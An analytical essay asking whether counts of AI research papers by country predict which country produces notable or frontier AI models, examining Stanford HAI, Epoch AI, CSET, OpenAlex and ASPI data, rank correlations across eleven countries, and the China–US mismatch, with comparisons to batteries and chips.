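# Do national AI paper counts predict which country builds the best AI models?

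## What would it mean for paper counts to predict frontier capability?

A country's AI paper count is the number of publications on artificial intelligence with at least one author at an institution in that country, or that number as a share of the world total. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that policy work on the technology competition between the United States and China increasingly uses research output as a yardstick. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, such as the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

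China publishes more AI papers than any other country, but the United States produces more of the AI models that specialists list as notable, and most of the strongest ones.

How puzzling that is depends on what the two tallies record, and on what "predict" means.

### How a paper gets its country

Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) counts papers by the country of their authors' institutions at the time of publication, regardless of the authors' country of origin. A paper by a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in California therefore adds to the American count.

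The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a much-quoted tally of papers by country. It gives every country on a paper one full count, so a paper with two authors at US institutions and one at a Chinese institution adds one to each country's total. Because such papers are counted more than once, the national totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that this is a frequent criticism of full counting.

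Fractional counting avoids this by splitting the paper among its authors, with two thirds going to the United States and one third to China. The OECD's AI observatory offers both fractional and raw figures, according to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*. Hung (2025) also found a steep Chinese rise using fractional counts for 2000 to 2025, so the rise does not depend on full counting. The counting method does matter for joint work, because full counting credits each paper to both countries. CSET found that in 2021, US-Chinese collaborations made up about 28 percent of the American papers in the top tenth of AI research by citations, and about 17 percent of the Chinese ones.

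Every count also depends on the database used. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million research publications. HAI starts with the computer science papers, uses software to identify the AI ones from their titles and abstracts, and reports on English-language work. It counted about 258,000 AI publications for 2024. The company Digital Science, using its own database, counted about 60,000 for the same year, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. The world totals differ about fourfold, which is a reason not to read much into any one figure.

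Stanford HAI lists the country as "unknown" for 39 percent of the 2024 papers, more than any single country's share, and suspects that a change in the database's metadata is the cause. If those papers divide among countries as the rest do, the ranking stands and every country's share should be nearly two thirds higher than the published figure. But they may not divide that way, since Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, cite earlier work showing that missing institutional data particularly affected Chinese institutions.

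Zheng and colleagues examined a problem that matters more for trends. OpenAlex shows China's output across all fields drawing level with America's in 2011 and then falling steeply until 2016, while two commercial databases show steady growth throughout. The researchers traced the bump to CNKI, China's largest national database, which holds mainly Chinese-language texts. CNKI supplied some 60 to 70 percent of the Chinese papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, but almost none by 2016. OpenAlex had labelled many of these papers as English, but when the researchers checked a random sample by hand, 99 percent were in Chinese. From 2016 onwards, OpenAlex's English-language count for China nearly matches the commercial ones, so recent comparisons are more reliable than those that reach back to 2011.

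CSET, by contrast, deliberately added CNKI to its collection, arguing in *Counting AI Research* that the language of publication is critical to any such count. Such choices can change which country leads. For 2018 to 2022, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China ahead in highly cited machine-learning papers, while CSET found the United States ahead. The two used different databases, methods of finding relevant papers and rules for dividing credit.

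### Notable models and frontier models

The usual count of a country's AI models comes from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A model in the database becomes notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
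- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- historical significance of a similar order
- the judgement of Epoch AI's staff that it matters as much as the others

The citation threshold may have changed, since the pages give different figures and Epoch AI's *AI Models* still gives 1,000. Epoch AI also cautions that the list is not exhaustive and that less prominent models can take months to appear.

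Epoch AI and Stanford HAI assign models to countries by slightly different rules. Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that developed the model, and lists more than one country for some organisations. Stanford HAI, which republishes the list by country, describes a rule like the one for papers, under which a model belongs to every country where an author of the introducing paper works. Epoch AI tags the Gemini models from Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, as both American and British. Stanford HAI credits Google with twelve notable models in 2025 but the United Kingdom with only one in total, so the British tag was evidently lost somewhere. This hardly matters for the United States and China, but restoring the tag could move Britain from near the bottom of the table to third place in a comparison across many countries.

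The citation condition is a bigger problem. A widely cited model paper adds one to its country's paper count, and the same citations can qualify the model as notable, so some correlation between the two counts is built in. Citations also affect the count of notable models less directly. A benchmark can be recognised on the basis of 100 citations or a peer-reviewed publication, and citations in later work may serve as evidence of a model's historical significance. Epoch AI also finds some candidate models through literature reviews and highly cited conference papers. It is hard to say how much this inflates the correlation. The effect is probably strongest for older models, since new ones seldom have time to gather 5,000 citations, and the most prominent commercial releases qualify on cost or number of users anyway. But the bias favours finding a link between papers and models, so a weak link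 is more informative than a strong one.

Even a perfect list of notable models would not measure frontier capability, because a country can produce many notable models without producing the best one. The list also includes specialised systems, such as the weather model GraphCast, that have no bearing on which country has the strongest general-purpose model. China had 30 notable models in 2025, yet Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier on its capability index, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, was American.

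Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out (compute is the computing power used to train, test and run a model). The definition at the start of this section is based instead on what a model can do. Under Epoch's definition, a large model that was trained badly would still qualify, and a model that matched its rivals with a tenth of the compute might not.

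### What goes into a frontier model

Building a frontier model takes ideas, skilled people, data, compute and money. The ideas include how to design the network and how to train it. The people turn those ideas into code that runs on thousands of chips at once, a skill they learn largely from experience. The data is the text, images and other material the model learns from, which for leading models amounts to tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Compute means enough advanced chips for training runs of more than 100 days, plus chips for the experiments beforehand and for serving users afterwards. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the price of a training run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at tens of millions of dollars.

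A paper records ideas best, if its authors wanted to share them. It gives the researchers' names and workplaces, but not how good they are or whether they have ever trained a large model. It may also describe the data and compute, but disclosure has become patchy. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models, and Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 38 percent of the models in its database.

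A paper count ignores what the papers say, so a minor variation on a known method counts as much as the design behind a whole generation of models. It also doesn't come close to reflecting the scale of spending on AI. According to Stanford HAI, US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, while government AI contracts and grants totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

Published ideas also cross borders. An engineer in Hangzhou can use a method from Toronto the day it appears, and vice versa, but the paper counts only toward the country where its authors work. A country's paper count is therefore a poor measure of the ideas available to its developers, though it is better evidence that the country has people who can understand and extend those ideas. CSET treats research as one of several inputs to innovation, and warns that counting papers works least well in fields dominated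 by commercial or military organisations, which publish less.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The weakest claim is that countries with more papers have better models in the same year. A ranking of many countries would support this if those that publish more generally had a more capable best model. The pattern should hold without the United States and China, and after adjusting for population or income, because large rich countries have more of nearly everything and their totals will correlate regardless of what research contributes. The claim would be weakened if many countries published heavily without having a strong model, or had a strong model despite publishing little. The reversal between the United States and China is one such exception. A correlation across forty countries could remain despite that one pair, but the pair matters most to anyone forecasting the frontier, and a rule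 that holds for the other thirty-eight countries but fails for these two would be of little use to forecasters.

A stronger claim is that a lead in papers comes before a lead in models, which would make the paper count a leading indicator. The evidence would have to include at least one case, and preferably several, in which a country passed another in papers and some years later passed it in models. Because countries that are ahead in models tend to stay ahead for a while, past paper counts should also improve on a forecast based on past models alone. A long lead in papers with no later lead in models would count against the claim, as would the reverse order, in which successful models attract researchers and the papers follow.

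The timing claim also needs a stated delay, or nothing can refute it. By CSET's count, China's share of highly cited AI papers passed America's in 2016. No Chinese model was at the frontier by the end of 2025, so a delay of nine years or less already looks wrong, at least for these two countries and this measure. A delay of twenty years has not been ruled out. A weaker version of the claim is that a paper lead comes before a narrowing of the capability gap (the distance between two countries' best models). That is easier to satisfy, but a gap can narrow for many reasons, so the narrowing alone would not show that papers caused it or even that they are a useful signal.

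Then there is the question of what papers add for a forecaster who already knows about compute, money and company laboratories. In the simplest form one fits

capability = a + b × papers + c × compute + d × money + e × company labs + error

and asks whether b is clearly above zero, or better, whether forecasts for countries and years left out of the fit get more accurate when papers are included. Evidence for this claim would be a country with many papers whose models do better than its chips and spending would lead one to expect. Evidence against would be forecasts that are just as good without the papers. This claim can hold where the same-year one fails. If China has much less compute than the United States, its models may trail the American ones and still beat what that compute would normally buy, and its research base is one candidate explanation for the surplus.

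The equation can also understate the contribution of research. If a strong university system trains the engineers who found the companies that build the models, company laboratories will absorb most of that effect once they are in the equation, and b may come out near zero even though the process began with research. A zero would mean only that the forecaster can ignore paper counts, since the country may still have needed the research to build the models.

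The data are also thin. Few countries have a model anywhere near the frontier, and Epoch AI's capability index starts only in 2023. That leaves very few data points for a fit with four inputs, so the argument over whether paper counts add information has to rely heavily on individual cases, especially China's.

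## How large is the mismatch between Chinese papers and American models?

In 2024, institutions in China published about 2.4 AI papers for every one from the United States. In 2025, China produced about 0.6 notable models for every American one. The United States therefore produced roughly four times as many notable models per paper as China did (2.4 divided by 0.6).

These figures come from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which also compares the two countries' citations and their shares of the year's 100 most cited papers.

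| Measure | Year | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Share of AI citations | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 35 | 59 | 0.6 |

Publication databases fill up slowly, so the paper data stop a year before the model data. Using 2024 for both would probably not shrink the mismatch. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) listed 15 Chinese and 40 American notable models for 2024, a ratio below 0.4, although Epoch AI has since added many 2024 models to its database.

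Stanford HAI has also revised its model counts for 2025. The first version of its 2026 report used Epoch AI's database as of February 12 and listed 30 Chinese and 50 American models, numbers that many articles still quote. The revised version uses the database as of April 22, and Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter now shows the higher counts. The total for all countries rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, while the Chinese and American counts together rose by 14, so some of the increase probably comes from new country labels on models that were already listed. The ratio of Chinese to American models hardly changed, from 0.60 to 0.59.

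Epoch AI also keeps a list of large-scale models, which are trained with especially large amounts of compute. More than half are American and a quarter are Chinese, so the ratio of Chinese to American models is below 0.5. The list covers several years, though, and China's share has been growing.

### Does China's lead shrink at the top?

China's lead over the United States shrinks and then reverses as the measure becomes more selective. China has 2.4 times as many papers but 1.6 times as many citations, so the average Chinese paper receives about two thirds as many citations as the average American one. China is slightly behind in the 100 most cited papers and well behind in notable models.

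Predicting models from total papers would be off by a factor of four, compared with a factor of about 1.5 when using only the top 100 papers. Much of the mismatch therefore depends on counting every paper equally.

The table doesn't establish that China produces quantity and the United States quality. Citations measure attention, which depends on language, the size of a research community and its citation habits as well as quality. Models also depend on chips, engineers and money, any of which could explain the drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the last row. And the top 100 papers already include some that present models. In 2023 they included the technical reports for OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM-E, according to Stanford HAI.

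The American lead in the top 100 is fragile, too. It is only five papers, and Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. If more than five of those have no author from mainland China, a count that combined the two would put China ahead. The lead has also shrunk quickly since 2021, when the United States had 64 papers on the list and China had 33.

Patents show a similar reversal. In 2024 China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide, about six times the United States' 12 percent. But Stanford HAI found that from 2010 to 2024 American patents received 52 percent of the citations from later patents, and Chinese patents 30 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the United States, because its share of patents was larger in the earlier years and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

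Hung found the opposite pattern in papers, with China's lead over the United States larger among high-impact papers than among all papers. Hung counts a paper as high-impact if its age-adjusted citations put it in roughly the top quarter of AI papers. Among the eleven countries and the EU bloc that Hung compared for 2025, China had about 38 percent of all papers and 48 percent of the high-impact ones, while the United States had 15 to 16 percent and 13 to 14 percent. China therefore had about 2.5 times as many papers as the United States, and about 3.6 times as many high-impact papers.

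The two results may be compatible. The top quarter is a broad group, while a few very highly cited papers can dominate a citation total. China could therefore be over-represented in the top quarter and still trail at the very top.

Hung's figures for average citations are harder to accept. They put China ahead of the United States since around 2019, with about 38 citations per paper against 15 in 2025. Hung downloaded the data in early 2026, when papers from 2025 had had only months to be cited, so an average of 38 looks more like a quirk of the data than evidence of a real lead. The top-quarter result is stronger evidence, and it means that China's lead does not always shrink as the measure becomes more selective. The American lead in notable models is better supported, since it appears in both versions of the AI Index and in the list of large-scale models.

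### Papers with no known country

Leaving out the 39.3 percent of 2024 papers with no known country means dividing each country's share by the remaining 60.75 percent:

China: 17.76 ÷ 0.6075 = 29.2%

United States: 7.29 ÷ 0.6075 = 12.0%

This correction assumes that the unlabelled papers are split among countries in the same proportions as the labelled ones. It changes China's apparent share of the world's AI research, but the ratio of the Chinese share to the American share stays at 2.4 because both are divided by the same number.

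The unlabelled papers are probably not a random sample. In Stanford HAI's 2023 data, they made up 20.7 percent of papers but received 7.5 percent of citations, about a third as many per paper as the rest. If missing records affect Chinese institutions more than others, as some earlier work suggests, China's true lead is larger than 2.4.

The unlabelled papers would erase China's lead only if American institutions had produced far more of them than Chinese institutions. If the two countries together account for about 41 percent of the unlabelled papers, as they do of the labelled ones, American institutions would need to have produced more than four in five of the two countries' unlabelled papers for the totals to be equal. They produced fewer than three in ten of the two countries' labelled papers.

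The published shares add up to exactly 100 percent, even though a joint paper counts once for each country. They are therefore probably shares of all country credits, not of all papers, so multiplying them by the world total of 258,000 gives only a rough number of papers. This doesn't affect the ratio either.

### Why other figures circulate

Published estimates of China's share of AI papers range from 18 to 36 percent. Most of the difference comes from how papers with no known country are counted.

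| Source and year of the papers | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023, as published | 23.2% | 9.2% | 2.5 |
| The same, without unknowns | 29.2% | 11.6% | 2.5 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024, as published | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| The same, without unknowns | 29.2% | 12.0% | 2.4 |
| Hung, 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% | 3.0 |

The 23.2 percent often quoted in the press is the 2023 figure from the previous edition of the AI Index. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), for example, put it next to the 2024 citation shares of 20.6 and 12.6 percent as though all three were from the same year. The article's figure for China's share of AI patents, 69.7 percent, is also a year old.

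China's recorded share of papers fell from 23.2 to 17.8 percent in a year, almost certainly because of missing records. The proportion of papers with no known country rose from 20.7 to 39.3 percent over the same period. Without those papers, China's share is 29.2 percent in both years, and the apparent American decline also disappears.

The Next Web also reported that China's count of notable models had doubled, from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. But the 2024 count comes from an older version of Epoch AI's database than the 2025 count. When Stanford HAI published the 2025 count, it also reported that releases had fallen in every major region since 2024. If that is right, the newer version lists more than 30 Chinese models for 2024, and China released fewer notable models in 2025.

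Hung's figures for 2025 are the highest, at 35.9 percent for China and 12.0 percent for the United States. They come from the OECD's AI observatory, which also draws on OpenAlex but has institutional data for only about 51 percent of the AI papers. The shares cover only those papers, so they are best compared with the corrected AI Index figures. Hung also splits joint papers between countries and uses a narrower definition of AI, which excludes work on language or computer vision unless OpenAlex also labels it as AI or machine learning.

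Hung puts China at 33.1 percent for 2024, so the 18-point gap between 17.8 and 35.9 percent can be split into three parts. Leaving out the unknowns accounts for about 11 points, differences in definition and counting for about 4, and the extra year for about 3. The last estimate is the least certain because Hung downloaded these figures in late 2025, before the database had all of that year's papers.

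Hung's ratio of 3.0 is higher than the AI Index's 2.4, probably in part because full counting of joint papers lowers the AI Index's ratio. By Hung's ratio, the United States produced about five times as many notable models per paper as China in 2025, instead of four.

### Which organisations made the models

Four companies made about half of the notable models of 2025. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 20, Google with 14, the Chinese company Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7, a total of 52 out of 102. In the first version of the count, the same four had 19, 12, 11 and 7, or 49 out of 95.

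A few organisations account for a larger share of models in America than in China. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (which made 5) produced 46 of the 59 American models, or 78 percent, if all of Google's count as American. China's four most productive organisations made about 22 of its 35 models, or 63 percent. Alibaba made the most by a wide margin, followed by the AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University with 4 each, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai with 3 each.

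With so few organisations involved, one company's release schedule can change the national comparison. Without OpenAI, the United States would have 39 notable models to China's 35. Without Alibaba as well, it would be 39 to 24, which returns the ratio of Chinese to American models to about 0.6. A company that releases many versions under separate names can add more to its country's count than one that releases a few strong models. Anthropic had barely a third as many notable models as OpenAI in 2025, yet in March 2026 it had the top model in the ranking that Stanford HAI uses to compare the two countries. The gap between 59 and 35 may therefore reflect release habits as well as ability.

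Highly cited papers are spread more widely across institutions than notable models are. Stanford University and Google had the most papers in the 2024 top 100, with seven each, whereas OpenAI made 20 of the 102 notable models. A few companies can determine a country's model count, while its paper count combines the work of many institutions. South Korea came third in 2025 with eight notable models, half of them from one company laboratory, LG AI Research.

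## Have paper leads gone with model leads, across countries and over time?

The 2025 figures for other countries show little sign that countries with more AI papers usually have more notable models, so the reversal between China and the United States does not appear to be an exception to a useful rule.

### Eleven countries in 2025

Hung gives 2025 paper shares for eleven countries, and Stanford HAI gives notable model counts for the same year, taken from the April version of Epoch AI's database. HAI credits Europe with two models in all, and France and the United Kingdom account for both, so Germany and Spain have none. HAI's chart covers selected countries and omits India and Japan, but they probably had none either, since the chart includes five places with only one model each.

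| Country | Share of AI papers | Paper rank | Notable models | Model rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 35.9% | 1 | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 12.0% | 2 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 9.8% | 3 | 0 | 9.5 | 42.25 |
| Japan | 3.1% | 4 | 0 | 9.5 | 30.25 |
| South Korea | 3.0% | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Germany | 2.8% | 6 | 0 | 9.5 | 12.25 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7% | 7 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
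| Canada | 1.7% | 8 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| France | 1.7% | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 12.25 |
| Spain | 1.0% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| Singapore | 0.9% | 11 | 1 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Countries with the same number of models each get the average of the places they fill, so the four countries with one model each, which fill places 4 to 7, all rank 5.5.

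The squared differences add up to 142. The calculation also needs the spread of each ranking, meaning the sum of the squared distances from the average rank. Eleven ranks without ties have a spread of (11³ − 11) ÷ 12 = 110. Each group of four tied countries reduces that by (4³ − 4) ÷ 12 = 5, which leaves 100 for the models. Then:

correlation = (110 + 100 − 142) ÷ (2 × √(110 × 100)) = 68 ÷ 209.8 = 0.32

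With only eleven countries, unrelated rankings land outside the range from −0.62 to 0.62 about one time in twenty, so 0.32 could easily be chance. Leaving out the United States and China and ranking the other nine afresh gives squared differences of 140 and spreads of 60 and 50:

correlation = (60 + 50 − 140) ÷ (2 × √(60 × 50)) = −30 ÷ 109.5 = −0.27

Among these nine, the countries with more papers had, if anything, slightly fewer models. The ordinary correlation, which uses the figures themselves instead of the ranks, is 0.64 for all eleven countries but −0.09 for these nine alone.

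Dividing both columns by population changes the picture, as does going back to the February version of the model list.

| Rank correlation | April model list | February model list |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven, totals | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Without the US and China, totals | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| All eleven, per head | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Without the US and China, per head | 0.82 | 0.42 |

On the April list, the per-head correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. They are strong partly because India's lack of models fits its last place in papers per head better than its third place in total papers. Research-intensive countries may also be more likely to produce at least one notable model.

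I would not lean on this, though, and the reasons are mostly arithmetical.

Dividing both counts by population tends to make them rise and fall together. It also ranks the four countries with one model each from smallest to largest, so Singapore's single model puts it just behind the United States. HAI's February chart had no model for Singapore, which is the main reason for the drop from 0.69 to 0.41. A training run is also no cheaper in a small country. Research intensity alone evidently doesn't put a country at the frontier, since Stanford HAI counts about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in both Switzerland and Singapore, against 65 in the United States.

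The totals are nearly as fragile. A single Indian model would raise the first correlation from 0.32 to 0.49, but crediting Britain with Google DeepMind's models would barely change it. Because so many countries have zero or one model, the data can't rule out a moderate relation between papers and models, but they offer no support for one strong enough to be useful for forecasting.

### India, Japan and South Korea

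India published more than three times as many AI papers as South Korea in 2025, but South Korea had eight notable models and India apparently had none.

Weaker papers explain only some of this. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts 186,797 Indian AI articles for 2019 to 2024, with an average of 11.4 citations each, and 47,772 South Korean ones, with an average of 24.6. That is about 2.1 million citations for India and 1.2 million for South Korea, so India still leads when citations are counted instead of papers.

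India has also had time to turn its research into leading models. It already ranked third in AI papers for 2013 to 2017, with 12,135 to China's 37,918 and America's 32,421, according to Chronicle India's *India Ranks Third in Research on Artificial Intelligence*. *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study* (D'Monte, 2025) lists private investment and patents among the country's weak points, and ThePrint reports that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. Those researchers may well help build frontier models for companies in other countries.

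Japan and South Korea make a better comparison, because they have almost the same share of papers (3.1 and 3.0 percent) and are both rich countries with large electronics industries. South Korea had eight notable models, while Japan apparently had none.

South Korea's model count also rose too quickly for its research output to explain. The country had no models in the AI Index published in 2024, one in the next edition and eight in the revised 2026 edition. Its share of papers rose only from 2.3 percent in 2020 to 3.0 percent in 2025. Five of the eight models came from a government programme to develop domestic foundation models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*.

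According to the same article, Stanford first credited South Korea with five models, then raised the figure to eight after the country's science ministry asked for a further check. Small counts like these are therefore unreliable, and other governments might also have found missing models if they had asked. Still, some evidence supports South Korea's position. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reported an assessment that ranked the country a "solid third" in AI, with the startups Motif and Upstage among the highest-ranked outside the United States and China.

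### When China passed the United States

The date when China passed the United States in AI papers depends on which papers one counts. *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 analysis by Cady and Etzioni for the Allen Institute for AI, puts it at 2006 for all AI papers. Hung finds much the same using OpenAlex, the successor to the database behind the Allen Institute's figures. Cady and Etzioni also counted any paper in Simplified Chinese as Chinese, and described a surge that began around 2001 and peaked in 2010. Chinese-language records from CNKI swelled China's total in OpenAlex over the same period, so the early date is probably due in good part to papers that few people outside China could read.

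In the RAND Corporation study *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) searched only English-language records and found that China caught up with the United States in 2008 or 2009. For each topic, they also measured how many years China took to match a given year's American output. American researchers published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, for example, and China first reached that number in 1993, a lag of six years. The average lag shrank by about 0.6 years per year and reached zero around mid-2011.

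Counts based on journals date China's lead over the United States later. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), China led briefly in journal papers in 2004 and again from 2017, and first led in journal citations in 2020. CSET found that China's output of papers in the top 5 percent by citations rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019, although by another CSET count China overtook the United States in 2016.

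| Measure | Counted by | China level or ahead from | Years since, by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, including Chinese-language ones | Cady and Etzioni | 2006 | 20 |
| AI papers in English | Ish and colleagues | 2008–09 | 17–18 |
| Journal papers | Stanford HAI | 2017 | 9 |
| Top 5 percent by citations | CSET | 2019 | 7 |
| Journal citations | Stanford HAI | 2020 | 6 |
| 100 most cited papers | Stanford HAI | not by 2024 | – |

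If AI is defined broadly enough, China no longer overtakes the United States early in paper counts. Draux, in *Research on artificial intelligence*, included fields such as bioinformatics and computational chemistry, and counted about 772,000 papers from the United States over roughly a decade to 2023, compared with 465,000 from China. Even under that definition, China had become the largest publisher by 2023.

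### What the forecasts got right

Cady and Etzioni made the most specific predictions. In 2018 the United States had 29 percent of the most-cited tenth of AI papers and China had 26.5 percent. They extended the linear trends of the previous five years and predicted that China would pass the United States in 2019 for the top half of papers, in early 2020 for the top tenth and in 2025 for the top 1 percent.

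China did catch up in highly cited papers, but it is hard to say whether it did so on the forecast schedule. CSET found parity in the top 5 percent in 2019, which fits the forecast for the top tenth or even suggests that China was ahead of it. But Etzioni's May 2021 follow-up with Jiangjiang Yang was still titled *China is closing in on the US in AI research*. ETO's *The state of global AI research* also puts the United States ahead in the top tenth, with authors on 36 percent of the papers to China's 31 percent. Those figures pool several years, so China could have overtaken the United States partway through.

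The closest available check on the top 1 percent is the much stricter list of the 100 most cited papers. The United States narrowly led that list in 2024, but its lead might disappear if institutions in Hong Kong were counted as Chinese, as Cady and Etzioni count them.

Forecasts that extend past growth rates can go badly wrong. In the data that Ish and colleagues collected, Chinese papers grew by about 34 percent a year until China drew level with the United States, while American papers grew by 11 percent. Had those rates continued from 2008, China would have been publishing more than six times as many papers as the United States by 2018. Instead, Chinese growth fell to about 8 percent a year as soon as the two countries were level.

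None of these four studies predicted which country would build the best models. Ish and colleagues warned against reading paper counts as a sign of who is "ahead", since the counts leave out how research benefits the country that hosts it. CSET said only that strengths in AI development would affect the two countries' relative capabilities. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did warn, in its final report of March 2021, that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It based this prediction on much more than papers, and the decade ends in 2031.

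Someone who used the Allen Institute's dates in 2019 to predict AI leadership would have been wrong about every major advance in language models over the next five years. The American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Meanwhile, China's share of AI papers rose from 21 percent in 2020 to 33 percent in 2024, by Hung's count. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has since become small, but the top model in Stanford HAI's comparison was still American in March 2026.

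Some of the publication data from those years did match the American lead in models. Stanford HAI noted in 2021 that the United States had significantly more cited papers than China throughout the previous decade at conferences, where leading AI researchers tend to publish. CSET found that the American share at 13 top AI conferences fell only from 55 to 51 percent between 2010 and 2019, while China's rose from 13 to 31 percent.

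The papers' topics were even more informative. American researchers had a disproportionate share of the top papers on transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, and on deep reinforcement learning, which developers later used to train reasoning models. Chinese researchers were strongest in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry. A forecaster who knew in 2019 that language models would matter most could have used these papers to predict the leading country fairly well. But few people knew that then, and it is easy to pick the right topic in hindsight.

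### The Critical Technology Tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank in Canberra, has made the most developed case that a lead in research comes before a lead in technology. Its Critical Technology Tracker, launched in 2023, ranks countries by their share of high-impact research in dozens of fields. ASPI searches the Web of Science database for papers on each technology, keeps the most-cited 10%, and divides the credit for each paper among the countries where its authors work. It also warns of a high risk of monopoly where one country has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and three times the output of its nearest rival.

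In the 2024 edition, the number of technologies in which the United States led fell from 60 of 64 in 2003–2007 to 7 in 2019–2023, while China's rose from 3 to 57. A December 2025 update put China ahead in 66 of 74 technologies.

ASPI acknowledges that this doesn't measure a country's present capability, and calls high-impact research a leading indicator of strategic intent and potential future capability. This is plausible, because governments fund research in the fields where they want to be strong, and the people who write the papers can later build the products. ASPI's main example is China's 2021 test of a nuclear-capable hypersonic missile, which surprised American officials. ASPI argues that they should have expected it, because China produced 48 percent of the high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonics.

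That example is weaker than it sounds. The 48 percent covers 2018 to 2022, so much of the research came out at the same time as the test or after it. The category also includes ordinary jet engines, and China's C919 airliner still uses engines from a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran.

Citation counts can also mislead, because a large domestic research community can lift its own papers into the top tenth by citations. According to CSET, highly cited Chinese AI papers receive only 35 percent of their citations from outside China. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024) found in *Paper Tiger?* that China had the strongest tendency of any major country to cite its own research. Correcting for this moved China from second to fourth in citations across all of science, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Domestic citations are still some evidence of quality, especially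 in a field where much of the best work is Chinese.

The ASPI tracker's results for individual fields are more useful than its overall tally. In the 2024 edition, the tally suggested Chinese dominance, but the United States still led in seven fields, including natural language processing, the field closest to large language models. That result matched the American lead in models at the time. It is unclear whether the data gave any advance notice, because American companies had already led in language models for years.

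### Batteries and chips

China leads in both battery research and battery production. ASPI credits it with about 65 percent of high-impact battery research, compared with 12 percent for the United States. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that China makes more than three quarters of the batteries sold worldwide, and two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, supply over half of those used in electric cars.

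It is less clear that the research came first. The lithium-ion battery grew out of work in Britain, the United States and Japan, and Sony brought it to market in 1991. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas developed the lithium iron phosphate chemistry that Chinese manufacturers now dominate. China added manufacturing on a huge scale, with subsidies and a large home market for electric cars. A growing industry also pays for research and gives researchers problems to work on, so some of China's lead in papers may result from its factories.

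Chips are the opposite case. The Emerging Technology Observatory's 2025 study of chip design and manufacturing research found that 34 percent of articles from 2018 to 2023 had Chinese authors and 15 percent had American authors. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the shares were 50 and 22 percent.

By contrast, Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's production capacity for the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8 percent, according to the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones in 2023, five years after TSMC reached volume production at that level.

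China's lead in chip research may be too recent to have had an effect. ASPI still ranked the United States ahead in advanced chip design and manufacturing in 2023, and put China ahead only in its 2024 edition. Advanced chips also require machines that published research can't quickly replace, above all extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it is not allowed to sell to China. Together, the two cases suggest that a research lead becomes an industrial lead when a country can also get the equipment, customers and production experience.

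### Which delays remain possible

If a lead in total papers brings a lead in models, the delay is longer than about twenty years counting from the Allen Institute's starting date, or seventeen counting from the English-language one. The delay would have to be longer than nine years counting from journal papers, and longer than seven counting from CSET's date of parity in the top 5 percent. These limits come from one pair of countries, and other conditions changed during the period, such as American export controls on chips. The limits are evidence against a fixed delay that holds regardless of circumstances, but they can't show what would have happened to Chinese models without the controls.

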